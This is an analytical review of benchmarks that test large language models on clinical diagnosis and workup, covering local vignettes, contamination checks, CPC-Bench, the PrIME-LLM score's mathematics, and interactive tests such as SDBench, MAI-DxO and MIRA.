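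GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 31 models tested, at 70.9%. Across all models, accuracy averaged 69.3% for treatment, 55.0% for diagnosis and 46.7% for predicting a diagnosis at the next hospital stay. Newer and larger models scored higher, which Xie and colleagues regard as a sign that the benchmark is sound. But those models also do better on licensing exams, so their higher scores can't show that the questions measure anything more clinical than an exam does.

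Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to local relevance in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. In three Kenyan counties, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 scenarios based on their work. Local doctors rejected those that were incomplete, not clinical or answerable with a yes or no, and the rest were kept as written. Fifty-one doctors then wrote answers by hand, at a cost of about $25,000. After quality checks, 5,107 scenarios had usable answers, and the researchers sampled 507 of these from 12 areas of nursing.

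Five models answered the same 507 cases in July and August 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The models' answers had higher average ratings than the doctors' answers in 9 of 11 areas. For agreement with guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, and the doctors averaged 2.86. For not omitting critical information, the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68, and the doctors averaged 2.58.

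The instructions favoured the models. The doctors wrote as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median answer had 100 words. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines, and their median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers have room for more of the critical information, and the raters may have recognised the models' answers by their style. More than half the doctors had been practising for less than a year. Agreement between raters was poor, with weighted kappas between −0.10 and 0.55. The study is fairly good evidence that these models could give thorough answers to Kenyan nurses' questions, but weak evidence of how they compare with Kenyan doctors.

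The benchmark's main strength is its cases. Kenyan nurses wrote them in the English they use at work, about problems they meet in clinics with limited drugs and tests. But the sample doesn't represent a nurse's normal week. It includes 46 scenarios from each clinical area that had enough, so emergencies involving gender-based violence count as much as the whole of adult health. Each area also has too few scenarios to compare models within it, and none are in Swahili or the other languages that patients speak.

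Adding questions makes a benchmark score more precise, but it doesn't make the questions more relevant to the decisions doctors have to make. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 507 independent questions and 0.4 with 60,000. A developer needs thousands of questions to detect small changes between versions of a model, but a clinic choosing a tool for its own patients would learn more from a few hundred good local cases.

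### Rewriting cases to protect patients

A detailed case can identify a patient even without a name. Before the specialists reviewed the NOHARM cases, doctors working with Wu and colleagues rewrote them by hand, adding, removing and changing details such as exact ages, laboratory values, past illnesses and drugs. They aimed to keep the clinical problem while making the case impossible to trace to a real patient.

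Small changes to a case can alter the right answer. Someone disguising the woman with pneumonia might raise her creatinine clearance from 30 to 55 mL per minute. This looks harmless because her kidney function is still below normal, but the usual interval between levofloxacin doses would change from 48 hours to 24, making the old answer key wrong. Specialists therefore need to check both the case and the key after rewriting, as they did for NOHARM. Rewriting can also make cases tidier than the originals. Wu and colleagues value eConsults partly because they lack context, but added clarifying information to some, which they acknowledge may have raised scores.

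Privacy rules can also limit which models researchers can test. Xie and colleagues used only commercial services that comply with US health-privacy law, and all seven models they accessed through those services were OpenAI's.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark cases or answers in a model's training data. The risk is highest for exam questions and published case reports, because copies are all over the web, and lower for unpublished records. Researchers must sign an agreement to use MIMIC-IV, but text derived from it circulates widely.

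Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders must look for indirect signs that a model was trained on the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options from exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. In September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna reconstructed 25.9%. Across twelve models, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct than on the others. The gap was 14.5 points when models had to answer without the options.

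A model may reconstruct a question from memory or by inference. Four names of heart drugs already suggest much of what the question is about, and a model that knows more medicine will guess better. The questions it can reconstruct may also be easier. Even if memory explained the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about 2 points (0.268 × 7.4) to the total score of a model that reconstructs 26.8% of the questions. Memorisation that this test detects therefore can't account for most of a score above 90%, although a model might also have benefited from having seen questions that it couldn't reconstruct.

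To test whether models had memorised hospital records, Li and colleagues cut radiology reports off in the middle of the findings and asked models to continue them. They compared each continuation with the hidden text and, because radiologists use many stock phrases, with an unrelated report. In GPT-5.5's continuations, 6.3% of ten-word sequences matched the hidden text exactly, compared with 3.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Nemotron-550B. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 matched the unrelated reports at all. The longest match was only twelve words, so the result does not prove memorisation, but the two commercial models may still have seen the reports.

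Another approach is to keep collecting new cases. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) updates a set of recent case reports twice a year, and *LiveMedBench* (Yan and Li, 2026) gathers cases from online medical communities every week. Of the 38 models that Yan and Li tested, 84% did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. Yan and Li attribute this to contamination, but newer cases may also be harder, or depend on guidance missing from the model's training data. If newer cases were harder, scores would fall at the same date for every model, whereas if models had memorised older cases, each model's score would fall at its own cut-off date. Renewing the cases also makes scores from March and September harder to compare, because they come from different tests.

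Wu and colleagues made 30% of NOHARM's cases public and kept the other 70% private. Models' scores on the two parts correlated at r = 0.95. That alone can't rule out contamination, because the correlation would be just as high if every model had gained ten points on the public cases. The researchers therefore deliberately contaminated two systems to see how contamination would affect their scores. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and the recommended answers in its prompt, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B on the public cases until it had memorised them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public part but not on the private one, and none of the models under evaluation showed that pattern.

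The check detects heavy memorisation well but slight exposure less well. If scores vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of up to about 9 points between 30 public and 70 private cases could arise by chance. Comparing one model's gap with those of other models would make the check more sensitive, since all are tested on the same easy and hard cases. The public cases have been online only since June 2026, so the check will matter more for later models than for most of those in the study. The check also depends on keeping the private cases private, and every test sends them to the companies that run the models. When Wu and colleagues tested the clinical retrieval tools, they asked for connections that would not store the questions.

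## Testing diagnosis from a written case

The simplest way to use a patient case is to give a model what the doctors recorded and ask what is wrong with the patient. Some benchmarks provide the whole case at once. Others release it in fixed steps, with the history first and the blood results later, whatever the model answers. Fixed cases make models easy to compare, but they leave much of a doctor's work untested because someone has already asked the questions and ordered the tests. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), where models must ask the questions and order the tests themselves, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met all the criteria in only 29.4%.

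### When a diagnosis counts as right

Most tests of this kind ask for a ranked list of diagnoses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is right, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which any of the first ten is. Suppose that, over five cases, a model ranks the right diagnosis first in two, third in one and eighth in one, and leaves it out in the other. Its top-1 accuracy is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, its top-3 accuracy is 60% and its top-10 accuracy is 80%.

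Neither measure scores the other diagnoses on the list. For the woman with pneumonia, "pneumonia" followed by nine absurd suggestions would get full marks, even though the list omits a clot in the lung, which a careful doctor would want to rule out. Top-10 accuracy also gives a correct diagnosis the same credit in tenth place as in first, though a doctor working down the list would have nine other conditions to consider before reaching it.

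Graders then have to decide how close an answer must be to the answer key. The LLM grader in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) has instructions to accept standard synonyms but reject any broader, narrower or different disease, so "bacterial pneumonia" would fail if the key gives "pneumococcal pneumonia". The Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5, is more lenient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) used it to grade OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 difficult published cases, and a 4 or 5 meant an exact or very close diagnosis.

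The choice of matching rule can affect a score more than the choice of model. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary of the journal version of that study, reports that the model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Counting near misses raises the 78.3% to 97.9%. Few rival models differ by 20 points on the same cases, so a top-10 score means little unless its matching rule is known.

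### The case conferences

Those 143 cases came from the clinicopathologic conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which have long been used to test machines. As Caruso recounts in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, Richard Cabot, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, made case discussions a formal part of teaching at Harvard Medical School in 1900. The journal has published them since 1923. At each conference, an expert who usually had no part in the patient's care is given the case up to a certain point and commits to a diagnosis before the patient's doctors reveal the answer. The format suits machine testing because each case is hard, has a fixed cut-off and comes with an answer.

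In the late 1950s, doctors and computing pioneers began using the conferences to study the logic of diagnosis and imagined computers that could solve the cases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested a working program on such cases. INTERNIST-1 held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed findings with two ratings, one for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. A disease gained points for findings it explained and lost points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings the patient didn't have. If the leading disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program chose it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked for more information.

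Miller and colleagues considered 42 conferences from 1969 but dropped 23 because INTERNIST-1 had no profile for at least one of the diseases involved. The other 19 contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right (58%), compared with 28 for the hospital's doctors and 35 for the experts at the conferences. A diagnosis counted only if the program committed to it or ranked it first, so 58% is roughly a top-1 score. The researchers warned against using the conferences to validate a program for clinical use, and wanted a trial with new patients before anyone relied on it.

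### CPC-Bench

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built CPC-Bench, a much larger test with ten tasks, from all 7,102 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) published between 1923 and February 2025. They had first presented it in September 2025 under the title *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. Ten doctors marked up a sample of cases, noting each event in the patient's course and whether each test result was abnormal, and a language model developed from their notes marked up the rest.

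| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | The full text of the case presentation | Ten ranked diagnoses |
| Testing plan | The same text | The next test or step in management |
| Literature search | A medical claim with its citation removed | Ten possible citations |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | The case in up to five steps | Ten ranked diagnoses at each step |
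| Question answering | A question on the case with five options | One option |
| Clinical reasoning | The full text | Evidence for and against each diagnosis |
| Information omission | The text without its normal findings | Ten ranked diagnoses |
| Visual question answering | A medical image with five options | One option |
| Visual differential diagnosis | Only the images and tables | Ten ranked diagnoses |
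| Image Challenge | An image, usually with a short vignette, and five options | One option |

On the differential diagnosis task, OpenAI's o3 had a top-1 accuracy of 60% and a top-10 accuracy of 84% over 377 cases from 2015 to 2025. Top-10 accuracy was 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 44% for the much older GPT-3.5. The top-1 figure for o3 isn't comparable with INTERNIST-1's 58%, because INTERNIST-1 was tested only on diseases it had profiles for, and someone first had to translate each patient's record into its vocabulary of about 3,550 findings.

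GPT-4.1 decided whether each list contained the right diagnosis. On 1,467 lists that doctors had graded, it agreed with them 86% of the time, with an F1 of 89%. If that F1 refers to correct lists, GPT-4.1 could have rejected up to a fifth of the correct lists, accepted up to a third of the wrong ones, or made fewer of each error. A perfect model might therefore score well below 100%. Buckley and colleagues describe top-10 accuracy as approaching saturation, and o3's 84% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

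The stepwise task measures how much a model's diagnoses improve as it sees more of a case, which a final score can't show. After the first event in a case, which might be the patient's months at home before admission, o3 listed the eventual diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o had gained 15. The two models were about equally good at guessing from little information, but o3, the newer model, made much better use of what came later.

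Removing normal findings, such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (no swollen lymph nodes), lowered top-1 accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on average in the revised version of the study, and by 4 to 5 in the original. Models apparently rely mostly on the abnormal findings. A doctor in a clinic has to think to check for swollen nodes, whereas a written case already includes the result.

With only images and tables, o3's top-1 accuracy fell to 19% and its top-10 accuracy to 40%. Buckley and colleagues take this as a sign that models are weak at reading medical images. But some of the drop must come from the missing history, since no doctor could diagnose many of these patients from a scan and a table of blood results. The Image Challenge gives clearer evidence of how well models read images. On the 230 questions that show a picture and ask for the diagnosis with no vignette, o3 scored 67%, ranging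 from 76% on skin images to 55% on radiology.

o3 scores 98% on testing plans, but the marking is generous. A plan gets the top mark if it matches what the hospital did or includes it among other things, so a model can earn it by ordering every plausible test. A different plan gets partial credit if it would have helped. The clinical reasoning task is stricter. It breaks an argument into triples of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence and a direction. For the woman with pneumonia, one triple would be (heart failure, high fever, against). The model's triples are scored for precision and recall against those in the expert's published discussion, so a sound point the expert didn't make counts as an error.

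Buckley and colleagues also built a system called Dr. CaBot, which shows o3 two similar past conferences and lets it search 1.6 million abstracts before it writes a discussion. CaBot got 81% of the text questions right, compared with 76% for o3 alone. Literature search could account for most of that lead, because CaBot found the right citation for 54% of claims and o3 for 27%. The 81% also counts every question equally, so the 1,869 multiple-choice questions together have about five times the weight of the 377 differentials.

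A conference discussant has to argue well as well as be right, so five doctors compared CaBot's written discussions with the published ones without knowing which was which. They rated CaBot's higher and identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials (26%). Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the low rate suggests that the doctors noticed a difference and credited the discussion they thought better to the human. The researchers instead conclude that the doctors couldn't tell the two apart. In October 2025 the journal printed a CaBot discussion next to an expert's, with a note from the editors that nobody had checked CaBot's for correctness.

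The conferences are public, but contamination is less likely to explain the scores because Buckley and colleagues found similar accuracy on cases published after the models' training data ended. Scores can also be higher when a document mentions the diagnosis. In a second test, they ran CaBot, now with GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed illnesses. It named the right broad category of disease for 69% of the patients, but only 38.5% on 26 letters that didn't mention the diagnosis. For 46 of the 72 patients, the answer counted as correct was only the leading suggestion of specialists who had reviewed the records.

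### PrIME-LLM

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference, following each patient from the first differential diagnosis to treatment. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Newer releases have since replaced all of them.

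The questions cover five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. Each question asks the model to select all the options that apply. Earlier answers stay in the model's context, and the next part of the case follows even if the last answer was wrong. Three runs per model produced 16,254 responses, which implies 258 questions. Medical students, one per response, matched the free-text answers to the manual's options and gave full credit only for an exact match.

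Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The group's earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), had found 71.7% accuracy for ChatGPT on 36 vignettes from the same manual. In both studies, models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues also calculated a failure rate, the share of questions that a model didn't answer fully correctly. This rate often exceeded 0.80 on differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, made the stronger claim that it exceeded 80% for every model.

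Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the model judges every option correctly, can produce a much lower score than partial credit. Suppose a differential diagnosis question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. The model would score 85% if each option earned partial credit, but only 20% (0.85¹⁰) under exact match. Exact match can lower scores on MR-Bench for the same reason.

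The published results fit this explanation. In a statistical model of the scores, accuracy was 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. If these accuracy figures had used the all-or-nothing rule, a differential score below 20% would put final diagnosis at around 40%, but models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. A final diagnosis may also require fewer separate judgements than a long differential, so the all-or-nothing rule would lower its score less. The 20% figure is only an illustration, because real errors probably aren't independent and option lists vary in length. Still, many of the lists behind the failure rate above 80% may have missed full marks by only one disease, so the rate doesn't show that four out of five were useless.

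Rao and colleagues also left reasoning off in models where it was optional, to test the base models. This probably lowered the scores. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 61 of the journal's case conferences at several reasoning settings. It listed the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time without reasoning and up to 82.5% with it. Top-1 accuracy rose from 43.9% at the minimal setting to 58.0% at the low one. Some models in Rao and colleagues' test, such as o1 and Grok 4, always reason before they answer, so the ranking compares them with models that had reasoning turned off.

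### What the area score measures

Rao and colleagues combine a model's accuracies in the five domains into a single PrIME-LLM score, which they designed to reward balanced performance. They plot the accuracies on a radar chart with five evenly spaced axes, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area a perfect model would cover.

Call the accuracies a, b, c, d and e, in order around the chart. Neighbouring axes are 72° apart, so the triangle between the first two has an area of ½ × ab × sin 72°. For a perfect model, each of the five triangles has an area of ½ × sin 72°. Dividing one total by the other cancels the common factor and leaves

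PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

This is one fifth of the sum of the products of neighbouring accuracies. If all five equal m, the score is m². If they differ, each can be written as the mean m plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. Multiplying out gives

PrIME-LLM = m² + (the average product of neighbouring deviations)

With deviations of around 0.1, the second term is at most about 0.01, so the score stays close to the square of mean accuracy. The published accuracies range from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring them gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the reported scores, which range from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4.

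Squaring is also why the scores are more spread out than the accuracies. Near an accuracy of 0.85, it multiplies every difference by about 1.7, including differences due to chance, so the wider spread that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage doesn't make models easier to tell apart. They report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two measures, so a hospital would pick almost the same models by PrIME-LLM score as by plain accuracy.

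The second term of the formula decides whether the score rewards balance, and its sign depends on which domains sit next to each other.

| Accuracies in order around the chart | Mean | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.727 |
| 1, 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.709 |

The uneven model in the middle row scores higher than the balanced one because its strong domains are next to each other, as are its weak ones. Reordering the same five accuracies lowers its score by 1.8 points, even though the model's abilities are unchanged. Averaged over all possible orders, imbalance lowers the score by only a quarter of the variance of the five accuracies, which is less than half a point here.

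The penalty is even smaller for the models tested. A model with a mean of 0.85 and the average gaps between domains that Rao and colleagues estimated would get about 0.73 on the differential and about 0.94 on the final diagnosis. With the domains in the order the paper lists them, its overall score would be 0.7220, compared with 0.7225 for a model with the same mean and no weak domain. Reporting the lowest domain score next to the mean would show an imbalance much more clearly, and it wouldn't depend on how the chart is drawn.

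### Do models settle on one answer too early?

Rao and colleagues conclude from the gap between differential and final diagnosis that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". That would be a serious fault, since a doctor who settles on pneumonia too soon may never look for a blood clot in the lung.

The failure rate doesn't establish that models settle on a diagnosis too early. A model fails a differential question if it leaves out one plausible disease or includes one too many, and adding diseases is the opposite of settling early. Separate counts of missing and extra diagnoses would distinguish the two errors. The scoring rule alone could produce much of the gap between domains, as the ten-option example shows. The data don't support the claim about clinicians either, because no clinicians answered the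 questions, and Rao and colleagues say they didn't design the study for such a comparison.

Following a model's list of diagnoses as a case unfolds would give better evidence. In CPC-Bench, o3's lists improved at each step, so the model was revising them as it received new facts. But the task requires ten diagnoses every time, so a model can't narrow its list too soon. The prompt in *From Hindsight to Foresight* would be a better test of this because it allows one to five diagnoses, with a confidence for each. Researchers could see whether a model drops an alternative before the evidence rules it out.

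Lopez and colleagues tested a related weakness by showing models a doctor's differential that lacked the right diagnosis. GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often than it had alone. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting showed no drop. A misleading differential can make some models miss diagnoses they would otherwise list, but the effect varies so much that it seems to depend on the particular model and settings rather than apply to language models in general.

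### Results for newer models

The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, reports results for models from late 2026 on a narrower task. Each model receives intake summaries for 900 synthetic patients. It has to flag the patients who need prompt attention, name a valid serious reason, and avoid flagging the others. A perfect score is 100, and a model that flagged every patient as a possible heart attack would score 0.

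In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. The newest models evidently still lose points on short written cases, though some of the losses may be due to the answer key. When the company reviewed an earlier version against the medical literature, it judged about two thirds of the penalised answers to be safe, and has since removed or corrected the disputed cases. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the literature reference for that revision, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped code the rules, so three of the five leading models helped make the test.

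## Testing how a model questions patients and orders tests

In an interactive case, the model starts with a few facts about a patient and must ask about the history, request parts of the examination and order tests to learn more. It sees only the results of what it requests. Unlike a case released in fixed steps, an interactive case tests whether the model looks for new findings as well as what it does with them.

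### The parts of an interactive case

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is a good example of the parts that most interactive benchmarks share. Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025).

Each case opens with two or three sentences, which have to give the model enough information to start without hinting at the diagnosis. One opening describes a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest images and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

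A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases findings on request. In SDBench, the gatekeeper is OpenAI's o4-mini, following rules that doctors wrote. It rejects vague requests, so the model being tested has to order a "CBC" (a count of blood cells) rather than "blood work". The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results, and it gives a finding that would settle the diagnosis only when the model being tested orders the exact test for it.

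Models often request information that the record doesn't contain, so the designer must decide whether the gatekeeper should reply that it is unavailable or make it up. SDBench's gatekeeper makes it up, which also causes problems.

Benchmarks differ in how they end a case. In SDBench, the case ends when the model commits to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. Other benchmarks limit the number of turns. A tight limit forces a model to start with the most useful questions and tests, but it may also cut off a careful model that was on the right track.

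SDBench puts a price on each test because a model could otherwise order all of them. A language model converts each order into a standard US billing code, and the price comes from a large US health system's 2023 price list. Questions and examination cost a flat $300 per visit, and a visit lasts until the model being tested orders a test.

Finally, a judge compares the diagnosis with the published one. SDBench's judge is OpenAI's o3, which gives a score from 1 to 5. A diagnosis that scores 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that it would lead to largely the same care as the published one. Doctors also graded 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it was too strict on four of those.

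### Same diagnosis, different work-up

Suppose two models take on the pneumonia case. The prices here are invented, except for the $300 visit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and examination | Symptoms, past illnesses, allergies, chest examination: $300 | Symptoms only: $300 |
| Blood tests | $150 | $150 |
| Imaging | Chest X-ray: $200 | CT scan with contrast dye: $1,500 |
| Total | $650 | $1,950 |
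| Diagnosis | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |

The two models are equally accurate, and Model A's workup costs $1,300 less. That difference doesn't account for the risk from Model B's scan. The contrast dye can harm weak kidneys, and this patient's kidneys work at about a third of the healthy rate. Model B hadn't asked about past illnesses, and it ordered the blood tests and the scan together, so the scan went ahead before the kidney result came back. Model B also has no information about her allergy, which will matter when it has to choose an antibiotic.

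An advantage of Model B's approach is that the scan can show a blood clot in the lung, which an X-ray usually can't. If 5 in 100 such patients had a clot, scanning all 100 would cost an extra $130,000, or $26,000 per clot found, and would expose the other 95 to the dye without benefit. Whether that is worth it is a clinical judgement that one case can't settle. A benchmark would need some patients who have the clot and many who don't. SDBench has no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a model diagnoses disease in healthy people.

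List prices are also a poor guide to what a test is like for the patient. A lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from the spine with a needle, is often cheaper than an MRI scan, yet most people would rather have the scan. Nori and colleagues use money as a stand-in for burdens such as invasiveness and delay, but acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider these directly. They also call their prices first-order approximations, since costs vary between hospitals and countries. The same prices apply to every model, so they can still be used to show that one orders far more than another. Reporting the number of invasive procedures and days spent waiting alongside the dollar figure would make it easier to see what the extra orders meant for the patient.

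### MIMIC-CDM

In 2024, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of this kind using real patient cases, in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. Their benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, has 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases. The model reads the history of the present illness, then requests a physical examination, blood tests and scan reports until it is ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

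The rules for using MIMIC data at the time prohibited sending records to companies such as OpenAI, so the researchers tested only models they could download, all based on Meta's Llama 2. Five such models scored 16 to 25 points below four hospital doctors on a sample of 80 patients when all the information was provided at once. Three of the models could follow instructions well enough to gather information for themselves, and their scores fell by another 11 to 13 points when they had to do so. Llama 2 Chat's score, for example, fell from 58.8% to 45.5%.

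Part of the reason was that the models didn't ask for the information they needed. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but one model, WizardLM, requested it for only 63.9% of patients. OASST, the best of the three at ordering blood tests, checked pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis and correctly diagnosed 44.1% of patients with the disease. The models also misread results they did have. When Hager and colleagues gave them each value with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, the models recognised between 26.5% and 70.2% of the low values. Their treatment plans also had gaps, as they usually recommended removing an inflamed appendix but rarely recommended surgery for a perforated bowel.

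The diagnoses also changed with the order and amount of information. Order matters more in an interactive case than in a fixed one because the model chooses it. Two models with the same medical knowledge could reach different diagnoses because one requested the scan first. Hager and colleagues reduced some of these problems by summarising progress and showing the models only abnormal laboratory results.

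These findings describe models from 2023 and don't show how current models perform. The method is still useful, especially the comparison of how the same model performs when given all the case information and when given only what it requests.

### A simulated emergency department

Two years later, Ferber and colleagues tested a much stronger system, MIRA, on records from the same database. Their study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes MIRA as an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated real cases in a simulated emergency department. MIRA questioned a virtual patient, ordered tests and prepared treatment, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions. The physicians it competed with used the same tools.

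The study covered 574 cases and eight diagnoses, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that these physicians were four experienced specialists, and that a second group, which included trainees, scored 71.1%.

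Across all the cases, MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of the patients with appendicitis and 92.3% of those with pancreatitis. The best of Hager and colleagues' models scored 82.0% on appendicitis, and OASST's score on pancreatitis was less than half of MIRA's. The two studies chose their patients separately, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but case selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap. MIRA did worse on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary infections (77.6%), which the doctors also found harder.

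MIRA ordered more blood tests than the specialists but substantially fewer scans, according to Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. Its better score therefore didn't come simply from ordering more of everything.

With 311 cases, a lead of nearly 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which patients were chosen. It could still be due to which doctors were chosen, because there were only four. They also worked in Germany, while the records and the diagnoses that counted as correct came from an American hospital. Ferber and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen MIMIC-IV in training. If the models had, their scores would be closer to an upper limit than to what a hospital should expect.

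Another concern is that a language model played the patient, using only what the medical record contained. Someone in an emergency department may forget a drug, answer a different question or get the dates wrong, but a doctor had already sorted out such problems before writing the record. The Decoder quotes the researchers' warning that the virtual patient's answers may have been "more structured than real speech". The researchers did make some patients very anxious, paranoid or in denial about their diagnosis, and had others speak only German or French, and MIRA did about as well with them. This is useful evidence on manner and language, but a calm patient who leaves something out is harder to diagnose than an anxious one who still gives the right facts when asked. A better test would have patients withhold or misremember a fact that the diagnosis depends on.

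### SDBench and MAI-DxO

SDBench uses harder cases than MIMIC-CDM or Ferber and colleagues' simulation, but it is better known for the system Microsoft tested on it, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information. The fifth checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

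In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone pursued a reaction to antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisoning among the possible causes in the first round, asked about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

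The example shows how much a well-chosen question can save, but it depends on the patient answering honestly. The gatekeeper answers from the case file, so a direct question about hand sanitizer gets a true answer, whereas a real patient might well deny drinking it. SDBench does not simulate such denials. Nori and colleagues describe the gatekeeper as an "oracle", and it replies in clinical language. Asking questions is therefore more reliable in SDBench than in a hospital, which most benefits systems that rely more on questions than on tests.

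Microsoft reported its first results in 2025, and *Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026. The new version's main result, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), is that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The detailed 2026 figures below come from a Chinese technology column, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

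| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| Doctors, not allowed to look anything up | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| **October 2026** | | |
| Doctors, allowed to look things up | about 36% | $4,725 |
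| GPT-5 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The doctors' score of 19.9% reflects their working conditions as much as their skill. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, although in practice specialists would see most of these patients. They worked alone in a text chat, without search engines, reference works or language models, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, though some of the original patients had puzzled doctors across a whole hospital.

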